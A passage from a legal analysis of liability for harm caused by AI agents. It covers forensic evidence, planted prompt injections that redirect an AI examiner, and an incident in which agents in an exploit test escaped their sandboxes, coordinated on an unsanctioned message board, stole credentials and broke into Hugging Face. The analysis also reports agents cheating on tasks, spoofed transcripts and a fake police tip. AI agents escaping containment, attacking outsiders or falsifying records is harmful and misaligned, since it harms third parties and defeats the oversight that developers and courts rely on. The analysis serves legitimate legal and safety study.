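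*SherAgent* (2026) uses a language model to search incomplete security logs and reconnect broken chains of events. This helps investigators decide where to look next, but the connections the model supplies are inferences, and the report to the court should mark them as such.

English and US courts can infer that a party who deliberately destroyed records did so because they would have damaged its case. With agents, someone else may have destroyed the records. In the software-release example, the attacker's last instruction made the agent wipe its own memory, so drawing this inference against the agent's owner would penalize the victim of the attack.

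Attackers can also plant evidence for investigators to find. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) note that suspects control most of what is on their devices and that an examiner has to read it closely. They showed that text planted on a seized device could change the conclusion of an AI system examining it. The text could also make the system write files to the analyst's computer or contact the internet, which might alert the suspect. The human examiner may never see such text, for example if it is white on a white background.

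Giving the AI examiner read-only access and no network connection prevents it from acting on planted instructions, but it can still reach a false conclusion. Filters that look for hidden instructions also miss a fabricated chat log that blames someone else, because the log contains no instructions. Investigators can protect themselves better by checking important findings against records the suspect never controlled, such as the bank's.

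### How an innocent operator gets the blame

Even a complete and genuine record can mislead. Suppose a dishonest employee of the Singapore firm programs its agent to approve the thief's account only when a request is marked "urgent". The Irish firm's agent marks this request urgent, as it does with every payment due that day. If an investigator replays the run without that word, the loss does not occur, so the Irish firm's agent passes the usual test for a factual cause.

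Du and Chen prove that an insider can do this with valid signatures and no forgery. Their system therefore reports a party's causal involvement separately from its culpability, which also requires a breach of duty. Negligence law makes the same distinction, which would protect the Irish firm here because the payment was urgent and marking it that way was not careless.

Disputes about messages are harder to resolve. If one agent rejects another's message, claiming its signature is invalid, an auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) shows that at least one of the two must be malicious, provided the network delivered the message intact, and assigns blame to both. Over many tasks, a dishonest agent will collect more blame than its honest partners, but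 a court deciding a single disputed payment has no such history to use. The rule from the case of the two hunters wouldn't help either, because one of the two firms may have done nothing wrong.

AI investigators can add their own bias. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), investigators running GPT-4.1 Mini were asked where in a chain of agents an omission had occurred. They blamed the first agent 95% of the time, wherever it had actually occurred. They almost never declined to name an agent, though they could have.

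The innocent party most likely to be suspected is the owner of a hijacked agent. If the thief had made the purchasing agent send forged invoices to other companies, those companies would trace the attack to the Irish firm's account with its model vendor. The identity attribution would be accurate, but the firm would be another victim. A vendor can reasonably suspend an account based on such a match, because it can restore the account the next day. A court should require evidence that the firm planned the attack or carelessly left its agent open to hijacking.

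## Who is responsible when a developer's agents attack an outsider unprompted?

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No attacker had hijacked them, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents, set their task and deployed them, so it could not blame another developer, deployer or user. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke any law, because hacking statutes apply to people who mean to break in.

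### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got online from 8 July through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, found login details that its users had exposed online, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls these actions "unintended" and describes them as a byproduct of models trying to solve the test.

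METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research jointly found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. The investigators depended on OpenAI for their access and data, and had six days to investigate, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

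Other developers have had similar incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic also disclosed that its models sent the police a fake tip during testing, as Stanciuc notes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

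### Why it was easier to identify OpenAI than the agent at fault

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also seen the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches left little doubt that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in.

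The agents' individual roles are much harder to separate. One agent found 14 users' login details and posted them on the message board. The next day an agent, perhaps the same one, found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data, and agents in separate test runs repeated it. They shared a credential they had recovered, and an agent in another run used it. Axios reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran low, and that the successor assigned jobs to other agents.

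Some of the agents' own records are also unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined were fakes or contained spoofed material. An investigator would therefore have to check a transcript against server logs before using it as evidence of an agent's part in the attack.

Even with perfect records, an investigator might be unable to single out one agent as the cause. If the investigator replayed the attack without the agent that found the 14 credentials, another agent might well find them, or find a different way in. Removing agents one at a time could make every agent look irrelevant, as with the two agents that each used a wrong bank account.

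This matters to engineers, but not much to a court, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. It would matter far more to a court if the 700 agents had belonged to twenty companies and met on a public message board. Each company could say that its own agents had only passed on a file. US law can hold people jointly liable for acting together, but that usually requires an agreement or knowing assistance, and the companies' staff might never have heard of each other.

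### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on two areas of law, neither of which is specific to hacking:

- **Unfair competition.** California prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, then failed to provide them.
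- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a community shares, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, and California's AB 316 likewise bars blaming an AI system's autonomy. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

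California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean anything from a break-in at another company to a brief visit to a forbidden web page. Some of the alleged incidents were clearly serious. Examples in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) include agents that took data from Australian government websites and others that reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

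California makes these allegations "on information and belief" and still has to prove them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

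The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert on 19 July revealed the problem, and it then contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, but in both accounts the alarm came almost a week after the attack ended.

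### What California could win

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged danger and give up profits from it. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, both defendants together would owe:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have some freedom in how they count violations, and a court that counted every customer OpenAI misled could arrive at a far larger sum. The order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than either sum, especially if it limited how the company tests new models.

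Hugging Face might recover very little from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state also asks the court to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), but restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally returns what a defendant obtained from the victim. OpenAI did not obtain the money Hugging Face spent investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems.

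The public nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. A California appeals court allowed such a claim in 2017 against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids, partly because the doctrine could then cover almost any harmful product. OpenAI can also argue that no nuisance is left to remove, because it withdrew the main model involved and tightened its test environment. California's best answer is its allegation that investigators have since found similar attacks, which would mean the danger is continuing.

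Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, which gives it a large advantage over a prosecutor or victim relying on hacking law.

### Who intended the break-in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, OpenAI's agents could not have violated the Act themselves. Most of the Act's other requirements fit OpenAI better than they fitted Perplexity, because the agents ran on OpenAI's systems rather than in a customer's browser, and Hugging Face had clearly not agreed to the intrusion. However, the Act's intent requirement is not met because no person intended the intrusion.

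The researchers who started the test wanted their agents to hack, but only targets set up for the purpose. In tort law, someone who throws a punch at one person and hits another is liable as if they had meant to hit the second. That rule depends on the intended punch being wrongful, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own targets.

The staff on call on 27 June might also be responsible. After an alert, responders found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. That advice may have been careless or even reckless. But the CFAA's provision on recklessly causing damage requires intentional access, and nobody on call is known to have expected a break-in at Hugging Face.

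A prosecutor could look at the company as a whole. US courts generally attribute an employee's intention to the company if the employee was doing their job, and some courts also combine what different employees knew. This could be damaging for OpenAI, because one team had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May, while the leaders in charge of incident response say they did not appreciate the importance of the message board in early July. But even combined, this knowledge does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers.

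Tort law also treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to happen. After 80 losses of control, a developer might be nearly certain that some agent would eventually enter someone's computer. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises courts to apply this rule only to harm to a particular victim or a small group. Otherwise, a company that builds a hundred bridges would count as intentionally injuring its workers, because it knows that a few accidents are almost inevitable.

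A court could instead attribute the agents' aims to OpenAI, much as it attributes an employee's aims to an employer. The agents left written reasoning, and noze reports that investigators traced their motive to learning how the test's scoring worked. In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed the simpler approach of judging AI systems by objective standards of conduct and holding the people and companies behind them to those standards. This would work well for compensation but is harder to justify for crimes, where punishment is supposed to depend on what a person had in mind.

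Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The fake police tip, which Stanciuc reports alongside the comment, is a good example. Many states punish people who knowingly give the police false information, but no employee had the required knowledge if none of them knew that an agent was sending a tip. Weil's remark is too broad if it includes civil claims, since someone can be negligent without intending any harm.

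The intent requirement also makes a developer that monitors its agents badly safer from prosecution than one that sees an attack and hesitates to stop it. If OpenAI's staff had watched the attack on 11 July and let it continue, a prosecutor would have had a much stronger case. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers. Negligence law corrects this imbalance because it also covers what a developer should have known.

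### Was OpenAI careless?

OpenAI's technical report supplies much of the evidence that a claimant would need:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents began using files as a message board; one used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file | The report describes no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package service | A team noticed forbidden internet access around this time |
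| 27 June | An alert led responders to the agents' network activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Took it offline and added protections |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got online again | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the attack | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

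OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. This is not an admission of negligence, because a court would judge the company by what was reasonable in June and July. But the timeline supports the state's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs, though "missed" fits the report better than "ignored".

OpenAI's best argument is that it fixed the flaw it had discovered, and the agents then found a different, unknown one. Ordinarily, a company isn't careless for failing to fix a flaw nobody knew about. But in June the same kind of agent had found a new flaw in the same service, so OpenAI had good reason to expect another. It could have added a barrier that didn't depend on that service, or waited more than two days after discovering the compromise before resuming the tests.

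OpenAI's report also concludes that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Switching off safeguards that stop a model from hacking was sensible, because the test could not otherwise measure the model's hacking ability. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts a person when an agent attacks a real company. A claimant could argue that such a monitor would have cost little and left the test results unchanged.

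Pusateri's point that every major lab has this problem helps OpenAI somewhat, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but that evidence is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy even though radios were not yet standard, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every lab has seen agents escape, it is also harder to call the next escape unforeseeable.

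If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would face a different obstacle, because California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. Hugging Face could answer that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its servers. It could also sue for breach of contract, since OpenAI was its customer and contract claims don't usually require intent or carelessness. The contract claim would depend largely on whether OpenAI's terms with Hugging Face covered agents that logged in with other people's credentials.

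An outsider that is attacked may never sue. OpenAI (2026) said it was addressing the incident in partnership with Hugging Face, and a company that works with the developer may prefer a quiet settlement. This is a good reason to let public officials sue as well. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI.

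### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Under negligence law, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would not have to compensate the victim if its agents still got out. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water escaped from a mill owner's new reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been personally careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

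US courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They commonly weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which might apply to this kind of testing as follows:

| Factor | Testing agents that can hack, with safeguards off |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Supported by the alleged 80 losses of control |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Uncertain, though an attack on a hospital could kill people |
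| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed |
| Few people do it | Yes |
| Unsuitable location | Hard to apply to the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, because tests can reveal dangers before a model's release |

Claimants face a tradeoff when they argue about reasonable care. California says that proper safeguards and oversight would have prevented the attack, which supports negligence but weakens the case for strict liability. In a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, a group of nonprofits takes nearly the opposite view, alleging that the companies know of no reliable way to control their AI systems (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If that is true, taking care is not enough, and negligence is the wrong basis for liability, as Hawthorne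 suspects.

The economist Steven Shavell gave an influential argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence law encourages a company to take care each time it does something risky, but not to do it less often. Suppose a careful test still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million break-in:

Expected harm per test = 1/10,000 × $5,000,000 = $500

Suppose a test is worth $300 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, but causes an expected $500 of harm to outsiders even when the developer is careful. Running it makes society $200 worse off on average. Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of that harm, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would skip the test or find a safer way to run it. The difference matters when a developer can launch tens of thousands of agents at once.

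Under strict liability, the victim would also not have to prove which precaution was missing. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but it could not see the alerts, the decision of 27 June or the state of the sandbox, which were all internal to OpenAI. The public knows about them largely because OpenAI published a report. Strict liability is also fairer, because an outsider gains nothing directly from the test and never agreed to its risks, whereas a customer who buys an agent can at least negotiate over them.

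The objections to strict liability are serious. Developers run these tests partly to learn what a model can do before they release it, so making tests expensive could lead them to test less. The risk of liability after release would partly offset this, but only if that liability were strict too. A small university lab might have to stop such research, even if it were more careful than a large company.

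Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion loss has no extra financial reason to prevent a $100 billion one. For disasters on that scale, licences or mandatory safeguards seem more useful than higher damages afterwards.

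Existing doctrine would also have to expand somewhat, because it mainly covers injury and physical damage, while most break-ins cause financial loss and expose data. A court would have to decide which agents' work counts as a dangerous activity, since ordering valves is very different from searching for security flaws.

A narrow rule would avoid many of these problems by making developers strictly liable for break-ins during tests in which they deliberately turn off safeguards on models they know can hack, while keeping negligence as the standard for ordinary uses. That would put the cost on the party that chose the risk and can best reduce it. The rule might not change the result for Hugging Face, because the evidence of carelessness is already substantial. It would help the victim of a developer that had built several independent barriers and watched every agent closely but still lost control.

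### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. David Sacks, who previously led White House AI policy, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

Companies know more than regulators about their own systems, and liability lets them choose the cheapest precaution. But this policy works only if someone can sue successfully, and after the Hugging Face attack the most obvious statute may not cover anyone. Victims also have to find out who attacked them. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. Such reports would include some of the information victims need to sue,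 but a legal duty to report would be more dependable than a warning.

Two proposals in Congress would change who has to pay. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer that had not set reasonable limits on its models' ability to hack would be liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, the proposals would differ mainly when a careful developer's agents cause harm:

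| What the developer did | Hawley–Murphy bill | Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Set no reasonable limits on hacking | Liable | Liable |
| Set reasonable limits, but its agents still broke in | Probably not liable | Liable |

The Hawley–Murphy bill resembles negligence law, but a specific statutory duty could save victims from arguing over whether the developer owed them a duty of care. The word "reasonable" weakens the bill, because OpenAI removed limits on purpose to measure what its models could do, and a court might accept that as reasonable during a test. The bill would work better if it also made courts consider how well the developer had confined the agents while those limits were off.

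Trahan's approach would compensate more victims, but applying it to every kind of harm could make a developer pay for things a customer controlled. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer was also the deployer and the user. But if a business bought an agent, removed its restrictions and gave it access to a competitor's network, the business should bear most of the loss. If the developer had to pay the victim, it should be able to recover that money from the business.

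## Which courts and whose law apply when an agent causes harm across borders?

The buyer's claims so far have mostly assumed that some court would hear them. But the buyer and the three companies are each in a different country, so their lawyers have to answer four separate questions:

- **Jurisdiction.** Which country's courts may hear the claim?
- **Applicable law.** Which country's law will the court use? It may not be the court's own.
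- **Evidence.** Can the claimant obtain logs and testimony from abroad?
- **Enforcement.** Will a country where the defendant has money carry out the judgment?

The buyer could succeed on the first three and still collect nothing if a French court found the Singapore firm liable but a Singapore court refused to enforce the judgment.

No court appears to have decided which country's courts should hear a claim, or whose law applies, when an AI agent's own act causes a loss across borders. The closest rulings concern online gambling, app sales, a data breach and the training of AI models. *Quoine v. B2C2* involved an English trading firm and a Singapore exchange, but the parties argued about contract law, and the trading program followed fixed rules.

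### Which EU court can hear the claim?

The European Union's *Regulation 1215 of 2012* (2012), known as Brussels I, sets common rules on jurisdiction. Normally a claimant sues a company where it is domiciled, which can mean its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. The buyer can therefore sue the Irish firm in Ireland.

In a tort claim, such as negligence, the claimant can also sue where the harmful event occurred, and may choose either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage occurred. The place of damage is not obvious when the claimant has lost money rather than suffered physical damage, such as to a warehouse.

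A loss in a local bank account may not be enough for a country's courts to hear a case. In *Vereniging van Effectenbezitters v BP plc* (2021), a Dutch shareholders' association sued BP in Amsterdam, alleging that BP had misled investors about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The investors had held their shares through Dutch accounts, but the shares were listed in London and Frankfurt. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a loss in a Dutch account did not by itself let Dutch courts hear the case, because BP had no legal reporting duties in the Netherlands and could not have foreseen being sued there.

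The buyer's French bank account would probably not be enough by itself either. But a firm that sells a payment service to French businesses can foresee a French lawsuit much more easily than BP could, so the buyer has a better argument than the shareholders had.

If the claim depends on what the Irish firm promised, it is a contract claim, and the buyer can also sue where the firm provided its service or should have provided it. An online service has no obvious place of performance, so the buyer would argue for France and the firm for Ireland.

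These rules help less with the other two companies. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, points out that EU jurisdiction rules are harmonised only for EU cases. Brussels I lets a claimant sue connected defendants together where any one of them is domiciled, but only if the others are also domiciled in the EU. French courts would mostly apply French jurisdiction rules to the Singapore and US companies. One such rule, Article 14 of the Civil Code, lets a French claimant sue a foreigner in France simply because the claimant is French. Courts outside the EU rarely respect a judgment that rests on the claimant's nationality alone.

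### Whose law does an EU court apply?

In tort cases, courts in every EU country except Denmark follow *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. They generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences were felt. There are two main exceptions. If both parties live in the same country, the court applies that country's law. If the wrong is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, for example through an existing contract between the parties, the court applies the law of that other country.

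French and Irish courts should therefore choose the same law for the same claim, and that law could even be Singapore's. It determines who is liable for someone else's acts, how to divide liability and how much to award. The court can refuse to apply a foreign rule that clearly conflicts with its own public policy, such as one that would lead to excessive punitive damages.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Online games of chance* (2026) describes a ruling that may help people who lose money online. An Austrian lost money to a gambling company licensed in Malta but not in Austria, and sued its two directors because the company was in liquidation. They argued that Maltese law applied and did not make them liable. He had sent his stakes from his Austrian bank to an account in Malta, but the court held that the damage occurred in Austria, where he lived. It reasoned that online games are hard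 to tie to a physical location, and that Austrian law prohibited unlicensed companies from offering them to him.

The judgment allowed a national court to find a closer connection with another country. But the court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had thought the Maltese bank and business operations were not enough to displace Austrian law, according to Mondaq's *The digital dice roll*.

A French buyer could argue that an AI agent's service is just as hard to locate, and that the damage therefore occurred in France. The argument is plausible against the Singapore firm, which has no contract with the buyer. It is incomplete, though, because no French prohibition comparable to the Austrian one protected the buyer. Against the Irish firm, a court might apply the law that governs its contract with the buyer.

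Product liability has its own sequence. Suppose a family in Lyon buys a US company's home assistant and it wipes their photos:

1. If the company marketed the assistant in France, where the family lives, French law applies.
2. If not, the court uses the law of the country where the family acquired it, if the company marketed it there.
3. If that fails too, the court uses the law of the country where the damage occurred, again only if the company marketed it there.
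4. If the company could not reasonably have foreseen marketing in the country this points to, its own country's law applies.

The exceptions for a shared home country and a manifestly closer connection also apply here. A developer that opens its agent to callers everywhere would struggle to rely on the fourth step, but a court would first have to decide whether listing an agent in an open directory counts as marketing.

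Even if French law governs, the court should take account of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. The Singapore firm could therefore cite Singapore's standards when a French judge assesses whether it was careless.

### When can a US court hear a claim against a foreign developer?

Personal jurisdiction is a US court's power over a particular defendant. A company can face almost any claim where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the claimant must generally show that the company deliberately established contacts with the state, that the claim arises from or relates to those contacts, and that hearing the case there would be fair.

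Recent cases show that a foreign company's online contacts with a state can be enough to give courts there jurisdiction over it. According to DLA Piper's *Ninth Circuit expands personal jurisdiction over foreign tech platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit revived a class action in California against 3Commas, an Estonian company that makes cryptocurrency trading software, over an alleged data breach. A year earlier, in *Briskin v. Shopify*, the same court had held that a company can aim its conduct at California without singling the state out.

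Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a California court refused to dismiss film studios' copyright claims against two companies behind an AI video service, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company's US trademark filings gave it sufficient contacts for jurisdiction. For claims under federal law, such as copyright, a court can sometimes count a foreign company's contacts with the whole country. The French buyer lacks this advantage because negligence is normally a matter of state law.

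Foreign manufacturers can still avoid being sued in US courts. Federal courts in Arizona and Idaho dismissed product liability claims against a Chinese electric vehicle manufacturer, according to Reed Smith, which represented the company. The Arizona court found that the company had not deliberately sought business in the state and that the claims did not relate to its contacts there.

An agent that another company's software selects at run time is harder to classify. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma had no jurisdiction over a New York car dealer merely because its customers had driven to Oklahoma and had an accident there. If a Californian company's purchasing agent picked the Singapore firm's checking agent from a directory, the Singapore firm could similarly argue that somebody else's software had brought it to California. But unlike the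 dealer, which could not control where its customers drove, the Singapore firm accepts and charges for each request and could refuse those from California. If it knowingly and repeatedly served Californian customers, a court would have good reason to find jurisdiction.

### Where is an agent?

Suppose an agent working for a French company runs on a server in Virginia and deletes a Singapore hotel's bookings. An Australian travel company then loses money because its customers have no rooms.

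| Possible location | Country | How much it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Server | United States | It could place some of the conduct there |
| User | France | Brussels I lets claimants sue the French company there |
| Direct victim | Singapore | Rome II would probably point to its law |
| Later financial loss | Australia | Rome II disregards indirect consequences |

Courts have given weight to different locations depending on the claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes *Cadence v. Yunjing*, a March 2026 case in which Chinese companies had allegedly obtained cracked copies of a US company's chip-design software from websites on foreign servers. The companies said they had done nothing in the United States. The judge held that breaking the software's protection counted as conduct in the United States because a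 licence file that protected it was in California. This was an early ruling based on the complaint's allegations and some evidence about jurisdiction, and the claimant still has to prove its case.

The location of a file or server is easy to establish but often arbitrary. A cloud company might run an agent's first step in Ireland and the next in Virginia without telling anyone, and neither the user nor the victim would have reason to expect that a different law now applied.

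The market a company aims at is a better guide. In December 2025, *The Netherlands courts have jurisdiction to hear a representative action* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) announced a ruling on Apple's Dutch App Store, which sells apps in Dutch to users whose accounts list the Netherlands. The court treated the store as a virtual space covering the whole country, so buyers could suffer damage in the Netherlands even if they were abroad when they paid. If the Irish firm ran a French version of its service for French businesses, the buyer could use similar reasoning. The buyer's argument would be weaker if the firm had one English-language website for the whole world.

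An Ontario court went further in November 2025, in a lawsuit by Canadian news publishers over OpenAI's use of their articles. Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* reports that OpenAI argued it was not located in Ontario and had trained its models elsewhere. The court took jurisdiction over six OpenAI companies and dismissed four others from the case, and OpenAI appealed. According to Sookman (2025), the court found that OpenAI was carrying on business in Ontario based on online activity alone, including a web crawler, advertising and services to local users. He doubts this finding because Canada's Supreme Court has required a physical presence.

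If an agent emails a false accusation around the world, each EU country uses its own rules to choose the law, because Rome II excludes defamation. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), describes how EU courts have split jurisdiction over internet harms in a "mosaic" approach, which lets the victim seek part of the compensation in each country where part of the harm occurred. The report also describes an expert's proposal to let victims sue where their life is centred, which would be much more practical for someone whose reputation an agent had damaged in twelve countries.

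*Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets* (Pathak, 2026) proposes basing liability on "demonstrable control" instead of territory. Control is a sensible reason to make the Irish firm pay, but it would be a poor test for choosing a court, because a claimant has to know where to sue before seeing the evidence that would show who had control. Amazon and Perplexity, for example, have argued for a year about who controlled a shopping agent.

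### Clauses on courts, law and liability

Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by contract. Suppose the Irish firm's standard terms specify Irish courts and Irish law, and cap its liability at a year's fees (€6,000). Under Brussels I, courts generally enforce a choice of court made in writing or recorded electronically in a lasting form. If the buyer sued in France first, the French court would normally have to wait for an Irish court to decide whether the clause was valid.

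The cap may matter more than the choice of court, because a valid cap would reduce a €100,000 claim to €6,000. Whether the cap is valid depends on the law that governs the contract. Under French law, for example, a clause that deprives the main obligation of its substance has no effect. A buyer could argue that the cap does this to a payment service's obligation to pay the right person, because the service owes so little if it fails.

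A clause that chooses the law for contract claims may not cover negligence. Rome II lets businesses choose the law for a future tort only in an agreement they "freely negotiated". It is doubtful that standard terms a customer accepts with a click qualify, and terms that one agent accepts from another during a task seem even less likely to.

It is also uncertain whether software has accepted such terms. Sookman criticises the Ontario court for not explaining how scraping a website with autonomous agents showed that OpenAI had accepted the publishers' terms of use. A purchasing agent that expressly accepts terms before placing an order is an easier case, because the law already lets people make contracts through software.

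Consumers have much more protection in the EU. If a company directs its business at a consumer's country, the consumer can sue it in that country's courts, even if the company is outside the EU. A clause signed before the dispute generally cannot take that right away, and a contract that chooses foreign law cannot remove the mandatory protections of the consumer's own country. But these rules apply only against the company the consumer has a contract with. If a family's home assistant passes a task to another company's agent, the family may have no contract with that company.

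An arbitration clause sends disputes to private arbitrators, and whether it binds a consumer can depend on the country. US courts usually enforce these clauses against consumers, but French law does not let a business impose one on someone who made the contract outside their professional activity.

A contract normally cannot bind someone who isn't a party to it, and can give that person only limited rights. According to Access Partnership's summary, a 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's IMDA found that contracts allocate risk well among the companies behind an agent but give harmed third parties little recourse. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that the IMDA paper did not reach firm conclusions.

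French law is unusual in letting someone sue in tort over the breach of a contract they weren't party to, if the breach caused them a loss. The buyer could therefore sue the Singapore firm for breaking its promise to the Irish firm. In July 2024, however, France's highest civil court held that a claimant who does this is also bound by the limits in that contract. If the Singapore firm had capped its liability to the Irish firm at €500, the buyer could recover no more than €500 through this kind of claim.

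The buyer may also be a party to the Singapore firm's contract. Its clauses apply directly to the buyer if the purchasing agent accepted the terms on the buyer's behalf, but not if it accepted them for the Irish firm. The two companies should settle in advance which of these the agent is doing, because a log of it clicking "accept" would not show whom it was acting for.

### How can the buyer get evidence from abroad?

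A court uses its own procedure to gather evidence, even when it applies foreign law. Presumptions and the burden of proof come from the law that governs the claim. A French court applying Singapore law would use French procedure to get the agent's logs and Singapore's rules to decide who has to prove what.

Within the EU, a French court can ask an Irish court to obtain evidence or, in some cases, can obtain it directly. For evidence in the United States or Singapore, the usual treaty is the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, under which courts send each other formal requests. The process can take months, and Singapore, like many countries, refuses requests for the broad pre-trial disclosure common in US litigation. An AI company may have deleted the relevant logs by the time a request arrives, so the buyer should immediately write to every company and ask it to preserve them.

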